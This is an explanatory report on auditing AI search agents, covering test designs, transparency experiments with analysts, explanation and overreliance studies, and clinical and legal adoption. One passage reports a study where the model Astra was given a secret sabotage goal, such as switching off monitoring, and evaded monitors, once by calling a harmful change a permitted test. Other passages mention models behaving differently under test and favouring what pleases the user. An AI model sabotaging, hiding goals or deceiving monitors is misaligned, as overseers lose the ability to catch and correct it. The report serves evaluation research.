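An operator who controls the collection can plant invented documents, each designed to test one constraint. In a hospital's test collection, one document might be a scan with no searchable text, another might use an antibiotic's brand name, and a third might carry yesterday's date. If the search finds every version except the scan, that suggests it misses documents without searchable text. Invented clinical documents should never go into the collection that clinicians use. The separate copy used for testing needs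 the same index settings as the real collection, or the results won't apply to the real system.

Planted documents test only the limits that someone has thought of. For example, they won't reveal that the search skips Spanish-language trials unless one of them is in Spanish. The elusion test can reveal such a gap because it samples from everything the search rejected, but it requires far more reading.

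### Asking the same question twice

Another test uses two queries that differ in one respect. Many of the explanation methods that Saha and colleagues survey already work by changing the input, and the same idea can test a goal or a constraint. An operator could check whether a manufacturer's name affects the ranking by asking about two invented trials that differ only in who paid for them. The pharmacist could check a stated date limit by asking for trials from either side of it.

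A language model's answers vary from run to run, so running each query once isn't enough to show whether the wording matters. Suppose the system cites a certain trial in two-thirds of its answers, whatever the wording. If the pharmacist asks the question once in each of the two forms, there is a 44% chance that only one of the answers will cite the trial, and the difference would look like an effect of the wording.

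Testers can largely separate the effect of a question's wording from random variation by running each version many times. If the system cites a trial in 18 of 20 runs when the question uses the word "bleeding", but in only 9 of 20 when it uses "haemorrhage", chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. The tester still won't know whether the cause is the query rewriting, the ranking or the model's choice of citations. The operator's log may help by showing that the rewritten queries were different, or that both searches returned the trial but the model didn't cite it.

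Paired queries could also provide some evidence about OpenAI's claim that advertisers can't influence answers. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions on a plan with advertisements and on one without, and compare how often the answers recommend the advertised brands. A difference might not be due to advertising, because the two plans may use different models or limits. Finding no difference would support the claim, but only for those questions and brands.

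In any behavioural test, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from usual. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI revised its discussion of Astra's alignment tests to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Test questions should therefore resemble ordinary work. A hospital with thousands of real questions to draw on can write such questions more easily than an outsider can.

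### Testing the goal itself

A search agent can pass many tests of individual constraints and still pursue a slightly different goal from its user's. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked whether a short exam, which they compared to a driving test, could establish that a robot has the right goal. In the paper, a goal is a reward function, which scores each situation, and the robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

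The robot counts as aligned, within a tolerance ε, if this holds for every starting situation s:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest expected total score that any policy could achieve from s, according to the human's reward function. V(s) is the expected total for the robot's policy under the same function. The definition therefore measures how much the human loses by leaving the decisions to the robot. The robot's internal scores can differ from the human's as long as its actions are good enough.

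A simplified retrieval example shows how a few questions can test this. Imagine a librarian who awards 10 points for each relevant trial and takes away 1 point for each page read. The agent reads pages in batches of five, and assume that it knows beforehand whether the next batch contains one relevant trial or none. The exam has two questions:

- Would the agent read a batch with a relevant trial, or stop? The librarian would read it, because 10 − 5 = 5.
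- Would it read a batch with no relevant trial, or stop? The librarian would stop, because 0 − 5 = −5.

An agent that awards only 3 points for a trial gets 3 − 5 = −2 for the first batch, so it stops too early and fails the exam. An agent that awards 7 points gets 2 and passes. It will also make the same decisions as the librarian in every case of these two kinds. The exam works without finding the exact weights. Brown and colleagues give a similar example of a robot crossing an island, where two questions about preferred routes are enough.

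The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must always choose whatever maximises its own reward, and that reward must be a weighted sum of features, such as relevant trials and pages. The features can be complicated, but the agent and the human must share them. If the agent's reward also includes pleasing the user and the exam doesn't test for that, the agent could pass and still give the pharmacist the answer they seemed to want.

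In small simulated worlds, exams with direct questions about the robot's weights or its preferences between routes classified every robot correctly. In a driving simulation with artificial human preferences, the best exams were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot, an exam based on real people's preferences was only 72% accurate, but this was a first attempt, and people's preferences rarely fit a formula neatly.

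For a language model, the larger difficulty is how the exam gets its answers. Asking the model which list of trials it prefers produces another self-description, which the agent may not follow when it searches. Brown and colleagues also studied exams in which the tester only observes the robot's actions. These can be fairly accurate, but they can't prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it faces the same situation. They also proved that two tests can cover an infinite family of environments, but the tester must be able to design both test environments and see the robot's complete policy in each.

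Another approach is to deliberately give a model a hidden goal and test what access people need to detect it. OpenAI did this with Astra in a simulated copy of some of its own services. The researchers gave the model a normal coding task and a secret act of sabotage, such as switching off monitoring, and told it to hide the sabotage. They removed the secret instruction from the record the monitors received. Because the researchers had chosen the hidden goal, they knew what the monitors should find.

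Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the model's chain of thought. Monitors that could see its actions caught much more. Astra almost never got past a monitor that could read the full record and was designed to catch as much as possible, though such a monitor will probably also raise many false alarms. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system was less successful, and Astra sometimes avoided the most urgent kind of alert. In one case, Astra evaded a specialised monitor with access to the full record by describing the harmful change as a permitted test.

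A hospital could use this design by secretly instructing a test copy of its search agent to favour one manufacturer's trials, deleting the instruction from the record, and seeing whether its pharmacists or automated checks notice. This would test how well the checks detect that kind of goal, but not whether the real agent has one. A preference acquired gradually in training might also be harder to detect than one given as an instruction.

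### Who can run which check

The table assumes that the outside auditor has the cooperation of the organisation that runs the relevant part of the system.

| Check | User | Operator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the queries and consulted sources | If the product displays them | Usually, from the log | From the operator's log |
| Search for known documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare paired queries | A few by hand | In large numbers | In large numbers |
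| Plant documents | No | In its own collection | In a test copy |
| Run an elusion test | No | On its own collection | On any collection it can sample |
| Inspect ranking rules | No | If it runs the ranking | With the search provider's help |
| Inspect the separation of advertising | No | No, for a hosted product | With the developer's help |
| Study training objectives | No | Only if it trained the model | With the developer's help |

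The operator is best placed to do everyday checks, because it has the logs and can often sample the collection. But when the agent searches the web, a hospital can't draw a random sample of the pages that a commercial search engine rejected, so it can't run a proper elusion test. It could restrict the search to a collection it controls, which would make recall measurable, but that collection might not include the trial the pharmacist needs.

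Checks also go out of date. A developer can replace the model, or the search provider can rebuild the index, without changing what the pharmacist sees on the screen. An operator can reduce this problem by recording the model version, prompt, filters, queries and consulted sources for each answer, and by repeating a fixed set of known-document searches and paired queries every week. If the results suddenly change, the operator at least knows which week's answers to review.

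## Does transparency help people reach better decisions?

Hepenstal and colleagues tested Pan's descriptions of its searches on ten intelligence analysts, only five of whom were shown the descriptions. The experiment was small, but it is the most direct evidence on whether showing goals and constraints helps. Researchers have tested explanations and sources on far more people, mostly by asking them to accept or reject a system's answer.

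### Who owned the phone?

The ten analysts came from the police, the National Crime Agency, the armed forces and the prison service, and each had at least three years' full-time experience. Hepenstal and colleagues paired analysts with similar backgrounds and split each pair between two groups. Both groups could read Pan's replies and see the records behind them as a network. One group could also open the panel describing the goals and constraints of each search, and the researcher encouraged them to do so.

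In the invented case, someone used a phone called IDMOB1 to text "I'll buy the gun" to Dan Govey, a criminal linked to a gang called DGX Bodywork. The analysts had to suggest who owned the phone. The evidence was inconclusive, but the researchers expected analysts to consider Paul Richards, who was connected to both the phone and the gang. Because of the pandemic, the analysts took part by video call and asked their questions aloud while a researcher operated Pan.

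The researchers transcribed the sessions and sorted the analysts' remarks by whether they concerned the case or the system, and whether they showed understanding or misunderstanding. They also counted gaps of more than three minutes between questions. Because sessions varied in length, the researchers compared rates per ten minutes.

| Measure | Predicted effect of the panel | p-value |
|---|---|---|
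| Understanding of the system | More | 0.042 |
| Misunderstanding of the system | Less | 0.005 |
| Gaps of more than three minutes | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Understanding of the case | More | 0.485 |
| Misunderstanding of the case | Less | 0.364 |

Here a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, if the panel had no effect. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. The panel significantly improved the analysts' understanding of the system but not of the case. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. Those with the panel reached one faster, and every long gap after the first six minutes occurred in the group without it.

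The transcripts show how the panel helped. The analyst who had taken a failed search to mean that there were no paths noticed the three-step limit about ten seconds later, after opening the panel. When Pan later returned the shortest path between DGX Bodywork and another business, the same analyst remembered that there might be other paths and planned two more questions to find them. Another analyst had learned that "associated" triggered a search for direct links only, and asked to try "connection" instead.

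Every analyst without the panel misunderstood the searches at some point. One dismissed Susan Leech, whose phone had been in contact with IDMOB1, as "a red herring". Hepenstal and colleagues attribute this to the analyst misunderstanding the search limits and therefore ignoring other connections between Richards and Govey. Another analyst assumed that a question about "connections" would return every indirect link, and so discounted an important suspect.

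But the panel wasn't needed to use the lead to Leech. A third analyst without it noticed six contacts between IDMOB1 and Leech's phone, saw that the records linked her and Richards to a domestic incident, and used both facts to argue that Richards was a suspect.

### How strong is this evidence?

The 2021 and 2023 papers both describe this exercise and include some of the same remarks from the same minute of the same session. They therefore report one experiment with ten people, and the second paper doesn't replicate the first.

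The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only a benefit. That seems a poor choice, because Hepenstal and colleagues cite earlier concerns that transparency might harm insight by overloading people. Two-tailed tests, which also allow for harm, would double the three significant p-values to about 0.08, 0.01 and 0.02.

Running five tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A common, cautious correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by five and accept only p-values below 0.01. The results for misunderstanding of the system and for long gaps both remain significant under this correction if the tests are one-tailed. If the tests are two-tailed, the result for misunderstanding falls almost exactly on the threshold and the result for long gaps is no longer significant.

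The 2023 paper reports p-values rather than group averages, which makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. In an ordinary t-test on two groups of five, a p-value of 0.005 requires the averages to differ by about two standard deviations, which would be a very large effect. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, so a larger experiment would probably find a smaller benefit.

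The measure of system understanding is also biased towards the panel. An analyst who has just read that a search stops at three steps is likely to mention it, and the researchers would count the remark as understanding. The result for long gaps has less of this problem. During the later gaps, analysts without the panel were often confused about how Pan had found its information. But the researcher was also asking scripted questions about the analysts' thinking, so the gaps include conversation as well as hesitation.

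Analysts who finished sooner did not necessarily reach better conclusions, and the case had no correct answer to score them against. They also worked on only one case, for up to an hour, so they had little chance to learn the software's limits by trial and error. People who used Pan every day might discover the three-step limit without a panel. The experiment is reasonable evidence that describing a search prevents misunderstandings about it, at least when analysts read the description, but much weaker evidence that the description improves the outcome of an investigation.

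### Explanations of wrong answers

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three sets of tasks, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI could do better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase that benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and an explanation that makes every answer more convincing will increase it.

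One might expect experts to resist this, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in each case. Some cases came with an AI's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 didn't. The explanations were images showing what the AI had relied on in the chest X-ray.

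Healthcare Dive reports that a standard AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the baseline, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The clinicians also saw predictions from systematically biased models. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that these predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not reduce the harm. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a drop of about nine points for clinicians who saw explanations, so explanations recovered at most a small part of the loss.

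An explanation can accurately reflect how a model works without changing what an expert does. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanatory images that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians presumably knew that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia. But to use this clue, they had to notice the highlighted area, work out what the model was using it for, and decide to disregard the prediction.

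Other medical studies leave the benefit of explanations in doubt. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

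The review also describes a study of 118 people that compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't clinicians, and higher trust isn't an improvement if the system is wrong.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. The researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation they acknowledge. A clinician who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation would have got every case right. The study can therefore show that explanations make correct advice more persuasive, but not that they help anyone recognise incorrect advice.

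### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A language model usually explains its answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer 48 questions with ChatGPT's help. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was correct, and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. After asking follow-up questions, such as why the answer might be wrong, they kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19.

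The main experiment had 308 American participants. Each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers took the AI's text from ChatGPT and the sources from the search engine Perplexity. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

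| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta in both rows. Without sources, the increase was 11 points when Theta was right and almost 5 when it was wrong. Sources on their own helped in both cases, raising agreement by about 6 points when Theta was right and lowering it by about 10 when it was wrong. Even with sources, though, more than two-thirds of participants accepted the wrong answer.

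Which display is best depends on how often the system is right. Suppose that share is *a*, and that people would behave as they did in the experiment. Their overall accuracy would be:

sources only: 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*)

both: 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*)

The two are equal when *a* is about 57%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both sources and explanations, and 69% with sources only. An operator who measured only overall accuracy would add the explanations. But people would then accept about 77% of the system's wrong answers instead of 68%. If one wrong answer could lead to a wrongful arrest, the operator might prefer sources only despite the lower overall score.

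Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Across all questions with sources, those who clicked spent an average of 2.11 minutes per question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect more careful people choosing to check.

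The sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found them real, relevant and generally accurate, and warned that bad sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. The audits of AI Overviews suggest this worry is realistic.

Participants were more likely to reject a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, Theta wrongly said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. When a wrong answer had a contradictory explanation, 30.3% of participants gave the correct answer, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planned which ones would, so those three questions may have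 been easier for other reasons.

Kim and colleagues deliberately used misleading questions, keeping only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The exact percentages probably wouldn't apply to professionals working in their own field, but the pattern is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' result, even though the systems and tasks were different.

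### A process that looks reasonable

A research agent can display every step it took rather than only a finished explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in such a record. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

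In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The result was wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. The estimate appeared in the record of the agent's steps, but that record was long and repetitive.

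The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised a wrong result 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

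Participants who accepted wrong results often said the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price. The flowchart helped participants follow the plan, but it also made the agent's mistakes in carrying it out easy to miss.

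The specification is closer to Pan's panel. Its requirements are similar to goals, and its assumptions include choices that limit what the answer covers, such as whether the family qualifies for a resident's discount. For the third study, the researchers built these lists into a new interface that linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's record. Each participant judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half the results were wrong.

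The paper reports accuracy of 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original. The counts below are worked out from its percentages and averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
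| Average confidence when accepting a correct result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants recognised the same number of wrong results with both interfaces. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people had rejected when using the original. Participants found errors faster with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report a Hedges' g of −0.65 for time, a medium effect, with a 95% interval from −1.54 to 0.12. Hedges' g is the difference divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples.

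The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, participants were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubts could have led them to check again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Participants' confidence in the wrong results they accepted rose by a Hedges' g of 0.85, which is conventionally a large effect, but the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. With only 11 such judgements for each interface, the true effect could be tiny or very large.

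The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to users' false confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own record, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Users could easily check that the requirements matched what they wanted, but checking that the agent had met them took much more work. One participant said of the agent's supposedly complete search, "I can't really check that." A hospital or police force that adds a list of goals and constraints to a language-model search could create the same false confidence, unless it checks the list against something other than the model's own account.

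### Does the extra detail distract people?

Some designers worry that details of a system's workings will hinder users. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), an often-cited source for this concern, tested the E-meter, a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall score, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the score. Both used the same simple model, which added up the weights of individual words.

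Before using the version with coloured words, the 74 participants expected it to be slightly more accurate than the other. After using each version to write about an emotional experience, they split 37 to 37 on which they preferred. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting. But scores on a standard mental workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions (p = 0.95), so the evidence for distraction comes mostly from those complaints.

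Some people preferred the simpler version because they misunderstood it. About a quarter of those who chose it thought it analysed the whole text rather than separate words. The colours let people see mistakes that were not visible in the overall score. For example, one participant had used "isolated" to express their most negative thought, but the E-meter had marked the word as unimportant.

In a second study with 12 students, the colours also conflicted with participants' simple theories of how the score worked. Some expected a text with more green words than red ones to score as positive, but a single strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Participants also objected to the program treating "I" as slightly negative, although research associates its frequent use with low mood. Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with a simple explanation and letting people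 ask for more detail. They also suggest that hiding some errors at first might help users form a working idea of the system.

That second suggestion is a bad fit for an investigation, though it may suit a program that comments on someone's diary. An investigator's simple theory might be that "No link found" means there is no link, and correcting that theory is worth some irritation. Pan already follows the first suggestion by keeping its descriptions in a panel that analysts have to open. It could also show a short statement of the most important limit beside every answer, for analysts who never open the panel.

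### What makes an error worth looking for

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes. Someone can do the task alone, check the AI's answer (perhaps with the help of an explanation), or accept it without checking. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't reduce the effort the task took, so there was no reason to expect them to reduce overreliance. They should help when they make checking easier.

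If a system is wrong once in every 50 answers and a check catches half of its errors, a user has to check 100 answers, on average, to catch one error. That takes 200 minutes at two minutes a check, or about 17 minutes at ten seconds a check. The ten-second check is much easier to justify for routine work, but the two-minute check might still be worth it if an error could send an innocent person to prison.

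Users can easily check a line stating "up to three steps" against what they intended. The contradiction about Brazil was also easy to spot, because both numbers were in the answer. Opening a source takes more effort, and tracing an agent's error through dozens of steps and screenshots takes even more. People could look at the X-ray images quickly but evidently struggled to find in them a reason to reject a diagnosis.

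Explanations can also change how likely an error seems. A fluent paragraph gives readers a reason to stop checking, even if nothing in it helps them check. This would explain why people did worst on Theta's wrong answers when they had an explanation and no sources. The new interface for Magentic-UI may have both made checking easier and made errors seem less likely, since people found errors faster but were more confident when they missed one. A designer who measures only the time saved would not detect the increased confidence.

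Expertise matters too, but knowledge of the subject isn't enough. In an earlier trial of Pan, people with little experience of network analysis misread the graph even when they understood how the search worked. Jabbour's clinicians followed a biased model despite their medical training, and some may not have known how to interpret the images. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, three people who knew language models well firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT's explanations described how it reached its answers, while many others thought they did to some extent. The experiments differ in their tasks, displays and participants, so they can't show how much each kind of expertise contributes.

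Time pressure may matter most outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues' participants checked sources in about 64% of cases when they thought aloud while a researcher watched over a video call, but in only about 26% when they worked alone online. Several people who tested Magentic-UI said they wouldn't make the same effort in everyday life. An analyst in a real kidnapping case may well check less than the ten analysts did, because those ten had a researcher to open the panel for them and no real victim to find.

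## Why are opaque systems hard to adopt where errors are costly?

Some analysts may refuse to use an opaque system at all. Hepenstal and colleagues write that poor transparency "prevents adoption of potentially useful technologies in policing environments". If so, opacity does harm even when it causes no errors, because the police go without software that could help them. In 2019 Cressida Dick, then head of London's Metropolitan Police, partly blamed low rates of solved crime on the time officers spent sifting through phone and computer data.

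### Reasons to refuse

An analyst may have to justify the method as well as the result. Two of the four analysts who commented on the scripted exchanges mentioned court. One wanted to be able to justify the system's rationale there, and the other wanted a "clear, logical, impersonal response, with reproducible steps, as a justification for court". A police commander about to commit officers to a line of inquiry may ask for a similar justification but have much less time to hear it.

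Opacity can also cancel out the time the software saves. An analyst who doesn't know whether to believe "No link found" has to repeat the search by hand or accept the risk that the software missed a link.

Repeating a search later may not show whether the first result was correct. Suppose an analyst reports in March that Person A and Person B have no link, and the case reaches court in November. A defence lawyer asks the police to repeat the search, and the software now finds a chain of contacts between them. Someone may have added a record since March, or the software may have learned from its users and changed how it searches. The analyst may also have misread the first result. Without a record of both searches, nobody can tell which happened.

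The analyst also takes the blame when the system causes an error. Software can't be held accountable, so its user has to answer for limits that a developer chose and the interface didn't show.

All these reasons are plausible, but the interviews are weak evidence that they stop people from using a system. The researchers didn't ask whether the analysts would refuse to use a conversational agent that explained nothing. One analyst mentioned "trust in the development pipeline", which suggests that some people might accept a system they can't inspect if they trust its developers.

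Refusing to use an opaque system can be reasonable. Hepenstal and colleagues think analysts are right to be wary of systems they can't inspect, and warn that trusting an algorithm without understanding its constraints could lead to poor decisions. A high adoption rate could mean that a system is transparent or that its users have stopped questioning it.

### What intelligence officials asked for

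Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied people further removed from the search itself. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the research, which covered machine learning and language models. Over seven months, the researchers interviewed people in intelligence and assessment bodies, held focus groups, and ran a simulated exercise with senior officials.

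The officials who act on intelligence wanted strong assurance about a system's performance and security. They had more confidence in AI that identified events than in AI that determined what caused them. They were also more willing to trust a finding if it had support from a non-AI source whose reasoning they could follow.

These officials mostly wanted tests and corroboration, which makes sense because a minister deciding on a military response isn't going to read a query log. Hughes and colleagues recommend a plain assessment for everyone, details of the system's performance and limits for those who ask, and a formal accreditation programme for the systems. But they leave the analysts' organisation responsible for evaluating accuracy and error rates, so the minister's confidence still depends on someone else having inspected the system.

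Corroboration works best for positive findings. For example, a photograph can confirm a software report that a ship left port. When software reports that a million messages contain no mention of an attack, however, another source could prove it wrong but could hardly confirm it.

Hughes and colleagues also write that an agency that refuses to use AI may miss important patterns and fall short of its profession's standard of comprehensive coverage. They cite an American estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on work such as transcription and research.

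Agencies seem to have decided that the benefits are worth pursuing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes organisations across the US intelligence community as "racing to integrate LLMs" (large language models). It also presents a working system that monitors posts on X for geopolitical events, and reports the system's weaknesses in handling adversarial content and producing analysis. However, a student thesis is weak evidence of what happens inside secret agencies, which publish little about how many of their analysts use these tools.

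### How many doctors and lawyers use AI search?

Figures for medicine are much better. Many are about OpenEvidence, an American company whose system answers clinicians' questions from medical journals and guidelines. Its answers include citations, so the system is only partly opaque.

A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 covered about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, though it didn't fund the work.

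OpenEvidence claimed in a January 2026 funding announcement that more than 40% of American physicians used its system daily, on average. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports a later company claim of 65%, without specifying how often physicians used the system. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* gives a much lower figure from a survey of physicians, in which ChatGPT was far more popular.

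The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered AI in general and drew on 1,692 physicians. According to its summary, over 80% use AI professionally, but this figure includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice had, while 72% reported at least one specific use.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) collects results from several surveys of the legal profession. One by 8am, which sells software to law firms, found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work.

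| Group and use | Figure | Who supplied the number |
|---|---|---|
| US clinicians using OpenEvidence in June 2026 | 703,265 | *JAMA* study, from company data |
| US physicians using OpenEvidence daily, January 2026 | Over 40% | Company |
| US physicians using OpenEvidence, October 2026 | 65% | Company |
| Physicians using OpenEvidence, undated | 36% | Survey that EMARKETER reports |
| Physicians using ChatGPT, undated | 83% | Same survey |
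| US physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care, early 2026 | 39%, up from 13% in 2024 | American Medical Association |
| Summer associates at law firms using AI at work, 2026 | 96%, up from 80% in 2025 | Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks reports |

The company's claim about daily use deserves particular caution. The company reported about 18 million consultations by physicians in December 2025, or roughly 580,000 a day. The United States has about a million physicians, so if 40% of them used the system every day, each would have asked only about 1.4 questions a day. That is possible, but it seems more likely that fewer physicians asked several questions each.

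Even going by the lower figures, opacity doesn't always prevent adoption. Hepenstal and colleagues may still be right about the police, though. A doctor can open a chatbot on a phone, but a police analyst can't paste confidential crime records into a public website. If police forces adopt these tools more slowly, security and purchasing rules may explain much of the difference.

The comparison casts doubt on blame as a sufficient reason to refuse AI, because doctors and lawyers are also blamed for their errors. A lawyer is responsible for every case cited in a brief they file, yet most legal professionals use AI. Perhaps they expect to catch its errors. A lawyer can check a case that a chatbot cites within a few minutes, but an analyst who gets the result "No link found" has nothing to look up. If this is the important difference, opacity should deter people more from searches where a missed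 item matters than from searches where one good source is enough. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The history of electronic health records also suggests that convenience matters more to adoption than transparency. They are much easier to understand than a language model, yet Anupam Jena, the *JAMA* study's corresponding author, notes that doctors adopted them slowly, and only after government regulation.

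### Substitutes for inspection

Citations probably reassure many users who never inspect a search. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave the system 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, although three abstracts had attribution errors. This is an achievement, given how often early chatbots invented references. But the researchers checked only whether the references existed and what kind they were, not whether they supported the system's clinical claims.

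According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language medical site iamedicale, the editors also warned in an editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study that a reference doesn't guarantee that the system interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient. The article also says that the JAMA Network licenses its content to OpenEvidence. Readers who see a famous journal's name beside an answer may think the journal approved the answer, when it only supplied some of the material.

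Doctors can also rely on an institution's approval instead of inspecting a tool themselves. In March 2026 the New York hospital system Mount Sinai announced that it would put OpenEvidence inside its electronic health records. A doctor who finds a tool there may reasonably assume that somebody has tested it. Physicians say they want similar assurances. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% called validation of safety and effectiveness important for adoption, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy.

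But clinicians sometimes start using a tool before their hospital approves it. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence, l’app usata dai due terzi dei medici* (2026), an opinion article in Avvenire, reports that another New York hospital system, NYU Langone, formally adopted OpenEvidence when its clinicians were already using it on their own. A hospital in that position may no longer be able to stop the use easily. It may still have good reason to approve the tool, since a formal agreement gives it some control over privacy and records.

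Convenience is the simplest explanation for most of this use. The system answers in seconds, and the company offers hospitals a free version. TechTarget reports that by 2026, 90% of each month's active users came back the next month, up from about 70% in early 2024. The average user asked 39.5 questions a month.

These are signs that clinicians find the answers useful, but the signs would hardly change if an answer missed a relevant trial. A doctor who gets a fluent, well-referenced answer and never learns of a better treatment will be just as satisfied as one who gets a complete answer. Avvenire criticises the company's founder, Daniel Nadler, for answering doubts about accuracy by pointing to which tool doctors use and trust, which treats popularity as evidence of quality.

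Doctors also use the system where they are least able to judge its answers. About 70% of surgeons' questions were on non-surgical topics, and across specialties the share of questions outside a doctor's own field ranged from 35% to 88%. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice asked more questions than those with over twenty. A doctor's expertise therefore often can't make up for what the system doesn't show. Using the system this way may still be sensible, because people need most help with what they don't know, and the alternative might be a hurried call to a colleague or no search at all.

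Advertising adds a goal that doctors cannot easily inspect. Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence expects to earn $400–500 million from advertisers this year. It argues that how a tool makes money eventually influences its priorities, although it says nobody claims the advertisements determine the treatments.

### Invented cases in court

The most visible evidence of what happens when people use these systems without checking them comes from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has since built a database of decisions in which courts found, or sometimes suspected, that AI had produced invented cases, false quotations or misrepresentations of real cases.

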